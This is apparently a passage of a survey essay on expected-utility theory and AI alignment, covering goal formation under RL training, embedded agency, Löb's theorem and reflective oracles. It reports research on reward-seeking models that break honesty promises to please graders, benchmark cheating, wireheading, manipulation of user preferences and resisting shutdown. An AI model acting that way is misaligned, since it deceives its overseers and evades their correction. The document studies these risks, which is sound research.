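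Ideally, an agent would in some sense understand that it may be flawed, but the expected-utility model seems to have a limit here. Suppose an agent gives two possible goals a probability of one half each. It then chooses as if it had a single utility function, the average of the two. Its programmers can persuade it that one of the two goals is right by giving it evidence. But if both are wrong, or if it has the wrong rule for learning from people, their objection gives it no reason to change its mind about its goals. It may still shut down because its utility function rewards shutting down, but not because it suspects that the function is mistaken.

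That may be good enough for the person who controls the shutdown button. It is less reassuring when the agent finds a way to influence people that nobody thought to include in the definition of manipulation. An agent that avoids only what the definition covers has no reason not to use it, whereas one that suspected its goals were wrong might ask first.

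## Where an agent's goals come from and how they change

An expected-utility model takes the agent's utility function as given. This rarely bothers economists, who usually treat people's tastes the same way. It matters more to AI developers, who train the agent themselves and want to know in advance what goals it will have.

An agent won't necessarily want what its developers reward, because different goals can earn the same reward, as with the two mice and the yellow plates. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead.

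### Goals as traits that spread

Researchers have borrowed mathematics from evolutionary biology to try to predict what training will produce. During reinforcement learning, a language model makes many attempts at each task, and the algorithm reinforces what the model did in the high-scoring attempts. A trait that correlates with high scores therefore becomes more common, much as a gene does when its carriers have more offspring.

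In its simplest form, an equation by the geneticist George Price gives the size of the change:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives to the attempt, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose a model looks for the grading script in 20% of its attempts, and that training gives those attempts a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 2. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 0.16 and the average weight is 2.2, so the share rises by about 0.07, to 27%.

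Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial policy whose reward depended on the hidden quality of each action. A trait that was only correlated with quality spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and Price's equation closely matched both changes. A model could pick up a goal in the same way, even if the goal had never increased its reward.

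The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation from population genetics. It relates the growth of a behaviour's log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, to how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this kind, every batch of training adds the same amount to the log-odds. A behaviour that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6. If each batch adds 0.05, the log-odds reach 0.4 after 100 batches, and the behaviour appears 60% of the time. A behaviour that starts at 20% but gains only 0.01 per batch reaches 40% after the same number of batches.

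The report measured behaviours before reinforcement learning began and fitted a single learning constant to one training run. Its predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant, it also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its "behavioral selection model" on the same two factors: how likely a pattern of thought is to begin with, and how much the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. A motivation in this model can be as slight as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. Redwood uses motivations only to predict behaviour, and does not claim that the system contains anything structured like one.

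Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments they have mostly made in words. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

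A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose training lasts 1,000 batches, and each batch in which a strategy helps adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If the batches are split evenly among ten environments, a strategy that works in only one of them helps in 100 batches, so its log-odds rise by 1. With 1,000 environments, it helps in one batch, and its log-odds rise by only 0.01. The strategy "work out what the grader checks and provide it" helps in every batch, so its log-odds rise by 10 in both cases. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start.

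As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, working that out and doing it helps in every task, just as reward-seeking does. If two strategies always earn the same reward, selection doesn't change their ratio, so the result depends on how common each was at the start. Reward-seeking has an advantage in tasks where the grader makes mistakes, so the quality of the grading may matter as much as the variety of the tasks. The equations also track only traits that somebody has thought of and knows how to detect.

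### Testing whom a model is trying to please

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a test that distinguishes the two strategies after training. They change what the model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers the reverse case, in which observers know an agent's utilities and infer its beliefs from its choices.

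Stating the new belief in the prompt doesn't work well because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. When a prompt contrasted the grader's preferences with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user would like. The researchers instead train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that describe a world in which the belief is true. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how other models behave, because the model could simply imitate that behaviour.

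An early version of the method failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. A shift towards the grader's taste could likewise mean that the model thinks users share that taste.

To rule this out, the method gives the model two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader likes compact list comprehensions and that users like explicit loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, and logit R is the log-odds of that rate, the measure of reward-seeking is

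logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive number means the model's choices favor the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right one each time.

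They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several points in a reinforcement-learning run that taught it skills but included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader during the run. Its choices between the other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less.

The most worrying result comes from a task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

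Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because honesty comes up in them so often, so the early figures may partly reflect the documents' subject. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, and its behaviour changed because of the belief that honesty is rewarded.

The method can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as protection from further changes to its goals. A model of the second kind would stop pleasing graders once they had no more influence over it. The results also don't cover tasks unlike those tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find the effect. One replication by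 one person can't explain the difference, but it's a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Predicting where a learned goal will apply is just as hard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general. For example, it suggested that a bored user try random expired medications. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found nearly the opposite when they trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model readily cheated on benchmarks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and it could see the grader.

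### Putting the training inside the model

An expected-utility model can treat an agent's goal as an output if it also models the agent's training. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) do this in *Training for Alignment*, where a principal, such as a firm, a family or an AI developer, has an agent that is biased towards actions the principal dislikes. The principal picks some situations and trains the agent how to act in them. The agent follows its training in those situations and acts on a new bias in all others. It chooses the new bias to minimise a weighted average of its losses by its old and new standards.

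Suppose the delivery robot prefers to drive 4 km/h faster than its owner wants. She can train it on half of its roads, and the loss from driving at the wrong speed is the square of the error. If the robot gives equal weight to its old and new standards, its new bias is halfway between the old bias and the trained behaviour.

If the principal trains the agent to drive at exactly the right speed on the training roads, it drives 2 km/h too fast on the other roads, so the average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If she trains it to drive 0.8 km/h too slowly, it drives 1.6 km/h too fast on the other roads, and the average falls to (0.64 + 2.56)/2 = 1.6. Gao and Wolitzky find that this kind of over-correction is part of the best training plan in their main model. A sufficiently pessimistic principal may do better to under-correct or not train the agent at all.

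They also ask whether the principal benefits from an agent whose preferences change easily. They call this property corrigibility, though it is different from accepting shutdown. The principal benefits if she knows which biases the agent could acquire and perfect alignment is one of them. Otherwise, easily changed preferences can do harm.

The expected-utility framework can be extended to predict which goal training produces, but only by assuming a rule for how training changes goals. Experiments like those on o3 are needed to test whether any real AI system follows that rule.

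### When the agent's concepts change

Merely learning more about the world can also leave an agent without a clear goal. Suppose an engineer in 1780 builds an agent to store as much caloric as possible in a tank. Many chemists of the time believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. The agent then learns that there is no such fluid.

Nothing in modern physics has all the properties of caloric. Heat makes things hot, but friction can produce more of it. Energy is conserved, but a cold lump of coal contains plenty of it. The agent will try to make the tank hot if it decides that caloric was really heat, or fill the tank with coal if it decides that caloric was really energy.

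An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its picture of the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal that an engineer defined in the old one may have no definite meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper and argued that an agent able to replace its ontology needs a well-defined procedure for translating its goal into the new one.

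Learning more physics doesn't help the caloric agent, which may already know everything about heat and coal. The axioms don't help either, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from a fixed list of outcomes, and no axiom connects preferences over one list with preferences over its replacement. Binmore's urn raised the same difficulty for probabilities, when an agent meets an event it had never considered. The caloric agent doesn't know how to apply its old utilities to the new outcomes.

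### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Part of the difficulty comes from attaching utility to complete descriptions of the universe. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against this picture, which he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

- An agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, and each world is more or less a complete physical configuration of the universe.
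- The agent's preferences are a utility function that gives each world a real number.
- The function is computable, which means that a program could calculate the utility of any world as precisely as anyone liked.

By the second tenet, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can identify beauty from a description of quarks. Someone has to rewrite that function every time the theory of physics changes.

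Demski gives a counterexample to the third tenet, which seems harmless because an agent presumably has to calculate with its utility function. In the example, pressing a button is worth 10, whichever day the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can represent a world as an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program reading the string can output 10 as soon as it finds a 1. But if it has found only zeros, it can never output −10, because the next digit might be a 1. So no program can compute this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

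Someone who accepts reductive utility might be glad to get rid of such preferences, because they lead to a paradox. On any given day, the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow to press the button, but it loses a great deal if it waits every day.

Demski's alternative is the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, from the 1960s. In it, probabilities and utilities belong to propositions, such as "the tank is hot" or "the robot takes the bridge". Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an agent can always divide one into more detailed ones, so there need not be any complete worlds at the bottom. The utility of a proposition must equal the average utility of the ways in which it could be true:

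U(A) = P(B | A) · U(A and B) + P(not B | A) · U(A and not B).

In the reductive picture, the agent derives everything else from the utilities of worlds. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory only requires the utilities to be consistent with one another. Demski calls his case orthodox because it stays within Bayesian expected utility.

To value its prospects, the agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Pressing is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its prospects are then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3, and its prospects are worth −3.3. After three days without a press, they are worth −7.8. Since pressing is worth 10, the agent presses the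 button at once.

Demski prefers to build on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics and computation. An agent of this kind may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. If waiting has some real benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. That belief is coherent, but the agent's owner could still reasonably complain, and Demski counts this as an alignment problem.

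In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that changing concepts are a real problem but argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, and include a proof of something useful about agents built this way. She also points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a solution that keeps the utility function but changes how the agent averages over its uncertainty, though it has its own drawbacks.

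Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and she has a counterexample to the easy treatment of the button. Suppose the agent presses the button on day n if and only if a randomly chosen computer program stops after n steps. Any finite number of days is easy to simulate. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, and no program can compute that number to any desired precision. Here the agent can compute neither the utility of a world nor its expected utility.

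In the discussion, Demski concedes that he combined three separate points into one false dichotomy for illustration. The points about propositions can hold without the one about computability.

If the caloric agent's goal had been "the tank is hot", that proposition would still be true or false under modern physics, and its utility could stay the same. This is an improvement over a utility function defined on arrangements of fluid. But the agent's goal was "the tank holds a lot of caloric", which it now considers false of every tank. The averaging rule then lets the agent assign any utilities to hot tanks and tanks of coal. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework can express either one as the new version of the goal, but it doesn't determine which to use.

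### Preferences that an AI system can influence

People's preferences change too, sometimes because of the AI system that is supposed to satisfy them. Suppose a news app recommends either serious reporting or gossip. At first, its user gets 6 units of satisfaction from a month of reporting and 2 from a month of gossip. After one month of gossip, her tastes change, and from then on she gets 9 from gossip and 1 from reporting.

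If the app maximises her satisfaction over a year, counting each month by her tastes at the time, reporting scores 12 × 6 = 72 and gossip scores 2 + 11 × 9 = 101. The app therefore spends a month changing her tastes. A year of gossip is worth only 24 by the tastes she has today, but 108 by the tastes she would end up with, by which a year of reporting is worth 12.

Requiring the app to serve only her present tastes would prevent this, but it could then never introduce her to something she might learn to love. Forbidding the app to influence her at all would rule out most recommendations.

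In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied models in which the reward depends on a person's current preferences and the AI system can change those preferences. They compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each definition either erred towards influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too risk-averse.

An expected-utility model can calculate every total in the news example and find the best recommendation once somebody has decided which tastes count. The model takes that decision as an input, just as it took the utility function. Asking the user doesn't settle which tastes count, because her answer will depend on when the app asks.

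### Refining one's own values

Some changes in an agent's preferences look like improvements to the agent even before they happen. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that an agent can expect to gain from working out its own values in more detail before it acts. They compare this result with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

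In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild. At first, each sees two options, to divide the orange or to fight over it, and one person's gain looks like the other's loss. Then they think about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than dividing the orange had seemed to when they hadn't specified how.

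London and Mohseni model this within Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. To refine an option A, the agent splits it into two more specific options, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", using a distinction it hadn't considered before. It doesn't know in advance what it will discover, but it has probabilities over the utilities u₁ and u₂ that the new options might turn out to have. Two conditions apply:

- The agent's present utility for A equals the average it expects after refining, U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂], where q is the probability of B₁ given A after refinement.
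- The agent thinks it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

Suppose dividing the orange is worth 5 to the arborist and fighting is worth 4. She thinks there is an even chance that the details won't matter, so that any division is worth 5. Otherwise one division will be worth 8 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The average value of each division is still 5, as the first condition requires. But if she reflects first, she can pick the better division, so her best option is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 on average, which is 1.5 more than if she chooses without pausing to think.

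The general argument works the same way. An agent can refine the option it currently likes best into two versions, and whenever they differ in value, the better one is worth more than their average. London and Mohseni extend the result to games, where they find that refining values still helps in expectation, even though Good's theorem can fail when other players react to what an agent learns. Refining values can turn a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss into one where both gain, and it can improve the bargains that players reach. They conclude that rational choice has two stages, in which an agent first refines its values and then maximises.

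The gain doesn't include what the agent loses by taking time to think, so an agent that would lose more than 1.5 from the delay should divide the orange without thinking further. The result also applies to an agent that spells out commitments it already has. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what someone wants, and their first condition excludes the news app's user. She rates a month of gossip at 2 today and can foresee that she would rate it at 9 after the first month. An agent that expects its values to move in a known direction doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem gives it no reason to welcome or resist the change.

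## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Expected-utility models usually treat an agent as separate from its environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and they interact in no other way. But a real AI system is a program on a computer, and that computer is part of the world the program reasons about. People can edit the program, accidents can damage it, and it may be able to change itself.

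### AIXI's place outside its environment

Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is the clearest case of this separation. At each step it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k it chooses

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what it might observe next and assumes it will take the best action at every later step, up to step m. The last sum gives the probabilities. It runs over every program q that would produce those observations and rewards in response to AIXI's actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. A 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, and AIXI discards any program that makes a wrong prediction.

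According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward if environments are as likely as AIXI's weights imply. Other agents can still get more reward in some environments.

AIXI enters the formula only as the source of the actions. None of the programs q computes AIXI's choices, because AIXI is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a video game player, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI may learn that rewards stop when a rock falls on a certain computer, but it has no hypothesis in which the rock changes how AIXI chooses.

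*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when the agent is inside the world. An embedded agent has no fixed channels for input and output. It is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of that environment. It can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

### Tampering with the reward

Although AIXI is outside the world, it can still interfere with its own reward, because whatever produces the reward is part of the environment. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. If it gets 10 units of reward a day by pleasing them and could get 1,000 by taping the button down, it will tape the button down as soon as it can. Until then, it may behave exactly as they hoped. Researchers call this kind of interference wireheading.

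Putting the source of the reward inside the agent doesn't prevent tampering if the agent still wants a high output from it. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that predicts the outcome of each plan and evaluates it with its present utility function. If that function counts delivered parcels, taping down a reward button scores 0 because it delivers nothing. This form of tampering is therefore a problem for the reward model, but the full expected-utility model can address it.

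The problem comes back when the designers can't write down the utility function, so they tell the agent to learn it from people. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of the drug. An agent that wants to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to hand it out, much as the news app had a reason to change its user's tastes.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

A maximiser has to compare what would happen under each of its options, including those it won't take. That is difficult for an agent that knows its own program. If it has worked out that it will take one action, it gives every other action a probability of 0. For each of those other actions A, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given A, P(A and B)/P(A), is 0/0, which is undefined.

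Agents that reason by proof can do something worse than get stuck. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and also knows that it will get whatever it takes. Its program has three steps:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y".
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take 5.
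3. Otherwise, take 10.

Taking 10 pays more, but suppose there is a proof of the statement P, "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The agent finds the proof and takes 5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5. The second half is also true because the agent doesn't take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, it is true.

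The agent can prove this much about itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system of logic can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's proof is valid and P is true.

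Several obvious repairs fail, including making the agent slightly unsure what it will do. An agent that nearly always turns left may conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect a right turn to go badly, and so keep turning left.

Another repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, in a way it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. This often works, but an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or dismissed it as an anomaly. If the agent concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and planned to steal regularly, it wouldn't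 get the job.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example of a machine that leaves a $10 bill on the table to show that nobody knows how to define "what would happen if I did this" for an agent that is part of the world. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will do this. Expected-utility theory takes the consequences of each act as an input. In Savage's version, for instance, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences.

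The safety question is whether an agent will correctly judge the options it rejects. An error about a rejected option can go uncorrected because the agent never tries the option. For example, an agent that wrongly believes that letting its operators shut it down would cause a disaster won't let them, so it won't discover that it was wrong.

### Uncertainty about what follows from what

An ideal Bayesian knows all the consequences of its beliefs, because the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. But a person or an AI system deciding whether a new program is safe to run can read every line and still be unsure what the program will do, even if the code and the input determine it.

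Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them whenever somebody proves something does not work, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough theory. All the agent's hypotheses are therefore wrong from the start, and its beliefs can swing back and forth instead of settling as proofs come in.

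Garrabrant and colleagues published a better theory, logical induction, in 2016. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The classical standard is that these prices must not allow any combination of bets that is certain to profit. No real agent can meet this standard, because somebody who has worked out more of the consequences can always find such bets. Logical induction requires only that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

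Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure meets this weaker standard. Its prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. It also learns patterns before proofs are found. If a fast program lists statements that are all provable but take very long to prove, their prices approach $1 about as quickly as the program can list them.

An agent that acts on these prices can calculate averages just as an expected-utility maximiser does. But at any finite time its prices may break the laws of probability, so it satisfies the theory's requirements only in the limit. The guarantees also provide little information about how good the prices are on a particular day, and the procedure is much too slow to use.

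### How long to think

Thinking takes time as well, which expected-utility theory normally ignores. Suppose the delivery robot has a first guess about which route to take. Another minute of calculation would improve its choice by 0.5 on average, and the delay would lose it 0.2, so it should spend the minute. But the robot needed time to estimate those two numbers, and perhaps it should first have worked out whether the estimate was worth making. That calculation takes time too, so a robot that had to justify all its thinking this way would never begin.

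The robot has to end the regress somewhere, for example with a rule that it always thinks for one minute. Its designer can choose the rule by expected utility, comparing how well the robot would do with each program that fits on its computer. The designer then faces the same regress, unless thinking takes the designer no time or effort. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar complaint about a theory by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which evaluates an embedded agent as a superintelligent designer would when choosing what to put into the world, a standpoint that nobody inside the world has. Expected utility can therefore serve as a standard for the robot's program, but the program can't apply it to every step of its own reasoning.

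Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws a much stronger conclusion from limits on computation. He argues that strict maximisation would recreate the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a system can focus on what is relevant without first considering everything. Humans have many overlapping values that rule out most options before they come to mind, and language models pick up similar filters from human writing. An agent devoted only to making paperclips would lack these filters. To remove every obstacle to its plans, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust and much else, and how its precautions affect each other. For instance, replacing wood with metal to prevent termite damage would create a risk of rust.

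Heylighen concludes that even a computer made of every particle in the universe couldn't search all the possibilities, and that a maximising agent would almost certainly never become able to exterminate humanity. He is right that exact maximisation is impossible outside small problems, but an agent can pursue a goal without searching every possibility. Language models write good answers to prompts, even though finding the best possible 500-word answer is, by his own account, also physically uncomputable.

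A system could use a learned sense of relevance in the same way to pursue an unintended goal. Heylighen thinks this is unlikely because the filters that determine relevance also carry human ethics. On this view, a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh. This is a claim about what training produces, so arguments about search cannot establish it. Learning from human writing did not prevent agents from hacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

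### Building a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself, or build a better agent to take over its work, raises the question of whether its goals will be preserved. Expected-utility theory partly answers this. A maximiser judges a possible successor by its own current utility function, so it has a reason to choose one with the same goals, but it may be unable to tell which successors have them.

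A successor worth building can do things its builder can't foresee. People often face a mild version of this problem. Someone driving to a new city, for example, plans the route but not every turn of the wheel, and trusts their future self with the rest. An ideal Bayesian doesn't need this trust, because if it knows that its successor will act rationally, it can already work out what the successor will do.

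Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons in the same system of logic. Suppose a cautious agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to build a faster agent that follows the same rule. It must first prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. For each action, this means proving □P → P, where P is the statement that the action is safe and □P means that P is provable. But by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. An agent that could prove this for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

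The successor could use a weaker logic, but then the logic would get weaker with each generation. If the agent instead trusts its successors without any proof, it puts a task off forever because it trusts its future self to do it. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop at a good enough outcome.

AI development has so far avoided this obstacle. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a forum post from March 2026, Cole Wyeth observes that self-improvement now looks less like an agent rewriting itself than like faster software engineering, and that the obstacle isn't relevant in the way people expected. Engineers and AI agents mostly test new systems instead of proving them safe. A test provides evidence rather than proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly prevent anyone from relying on it. But a test covers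 only the situations somebody thought to include, and a successor may have goals that show up in other situations.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers what an agent would need to modify itself without engineers. It proves that a finite, self-contained system with complete control over its own modification must be able to produce its full source code. The theorem doesn't apply if somebody else supplies the code, for example by giving a model a file of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). AI agents that work on their developer's code may already be given access to their own.

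### Predicting agents that predict you

AIXI has trouble modeling other agents like itself, just as it has trouble modeling itself. Its hypotheses include only computable worlds, and a world that contains a second AIXI is uncomputable. The same problem affects any theory of how advanced AI agents would treat each other.

Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might be using, and each plays the best response to their beliefs about which one it is. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem. If the second player adds it, their beliefs change and their own best response may change too, to a strategy missing from the first player's list. A solution is a list that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy on that same list the other player is using.

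In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle as a way to avoid the circularity. It is an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another. A program submits a number p and another program, which may also use the oracle. The oracle returns "yes" if the other program will output 1 with probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p.

A program could query a reflective oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, here 1/2. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

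Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to define a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. That paper didn't fully solve the original version of the problem, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues did in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class.

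When such players repeat a known game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. If they don't know the game, their play still approaches one if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A computer can approximate the strategies with a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although it can never tell how close it has come.

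These players are expected-utility maximisers in the full sense. The oracle enlarges the set of hypotheses they can hold but doesn't change the axioms or the assumption of unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, but add that it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct way to put AIXI into its world, which is to predict its actions and observations together as one sequence. This can fail even in a very simple environment, where the reward is always a copy of the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match. No program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. The predictor's probabilities can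 add up to less than 1, and rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment of this kind.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle doesn't have this weakness, even for patterns that involve chance. For example, every second bit of a sequence might copy the one before, while the other bits follow no pattern. Because programs can consult the oracle about the predictor, one of the predictor's hypotheses is "every second bit is a copy, and for the rest, use the predictor's own probabilities". This hypothesis does exactly as well as the predictor on the patternless bits and predicts the copies perfectly.

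The predictor's total loss can exceed that of any of its hypotheses by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's length. If that amount is 20 bits, the predictor can give a copied bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times in the infinite sequence. An agent could therefore learn how its world responds to it without being able to predict everything in that world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the boundary between agent and environment. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. As an alternative to reflective oracles, the paper constructs a universal predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge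 on the truth even while other agents are still learning.

In these models, an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of one AI system can each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9 values cooperating at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. In standard game theory, the agent should defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever its copy does.

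Evidential and causal decision theory both average utilities weighted by probabilities. The evidential version, which includes Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, lets those probabilities depend on what the agent's action is evidence for, while the causal version lets them depend only on what the action causes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't determine which to use, because they start with lotteries whose probabilities are given.

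### Preparing for the worst case

Kusum's result about prediction holds for any sequence, but the results about how well these agents act require one of their hypotheses to be true. A household robot won't meet that condition, because it can't hold an exact model of the people it lives with. Its predictions may still be nearly as accurate as those of its best hypothesis, but that doesn't guarantee that it will act well.

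Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions. For example, it can specify how cups fall but only set limits on what people will do. The agent values each plan by its expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest value. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent keeps a record of the utility its plan would have achieved in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan.

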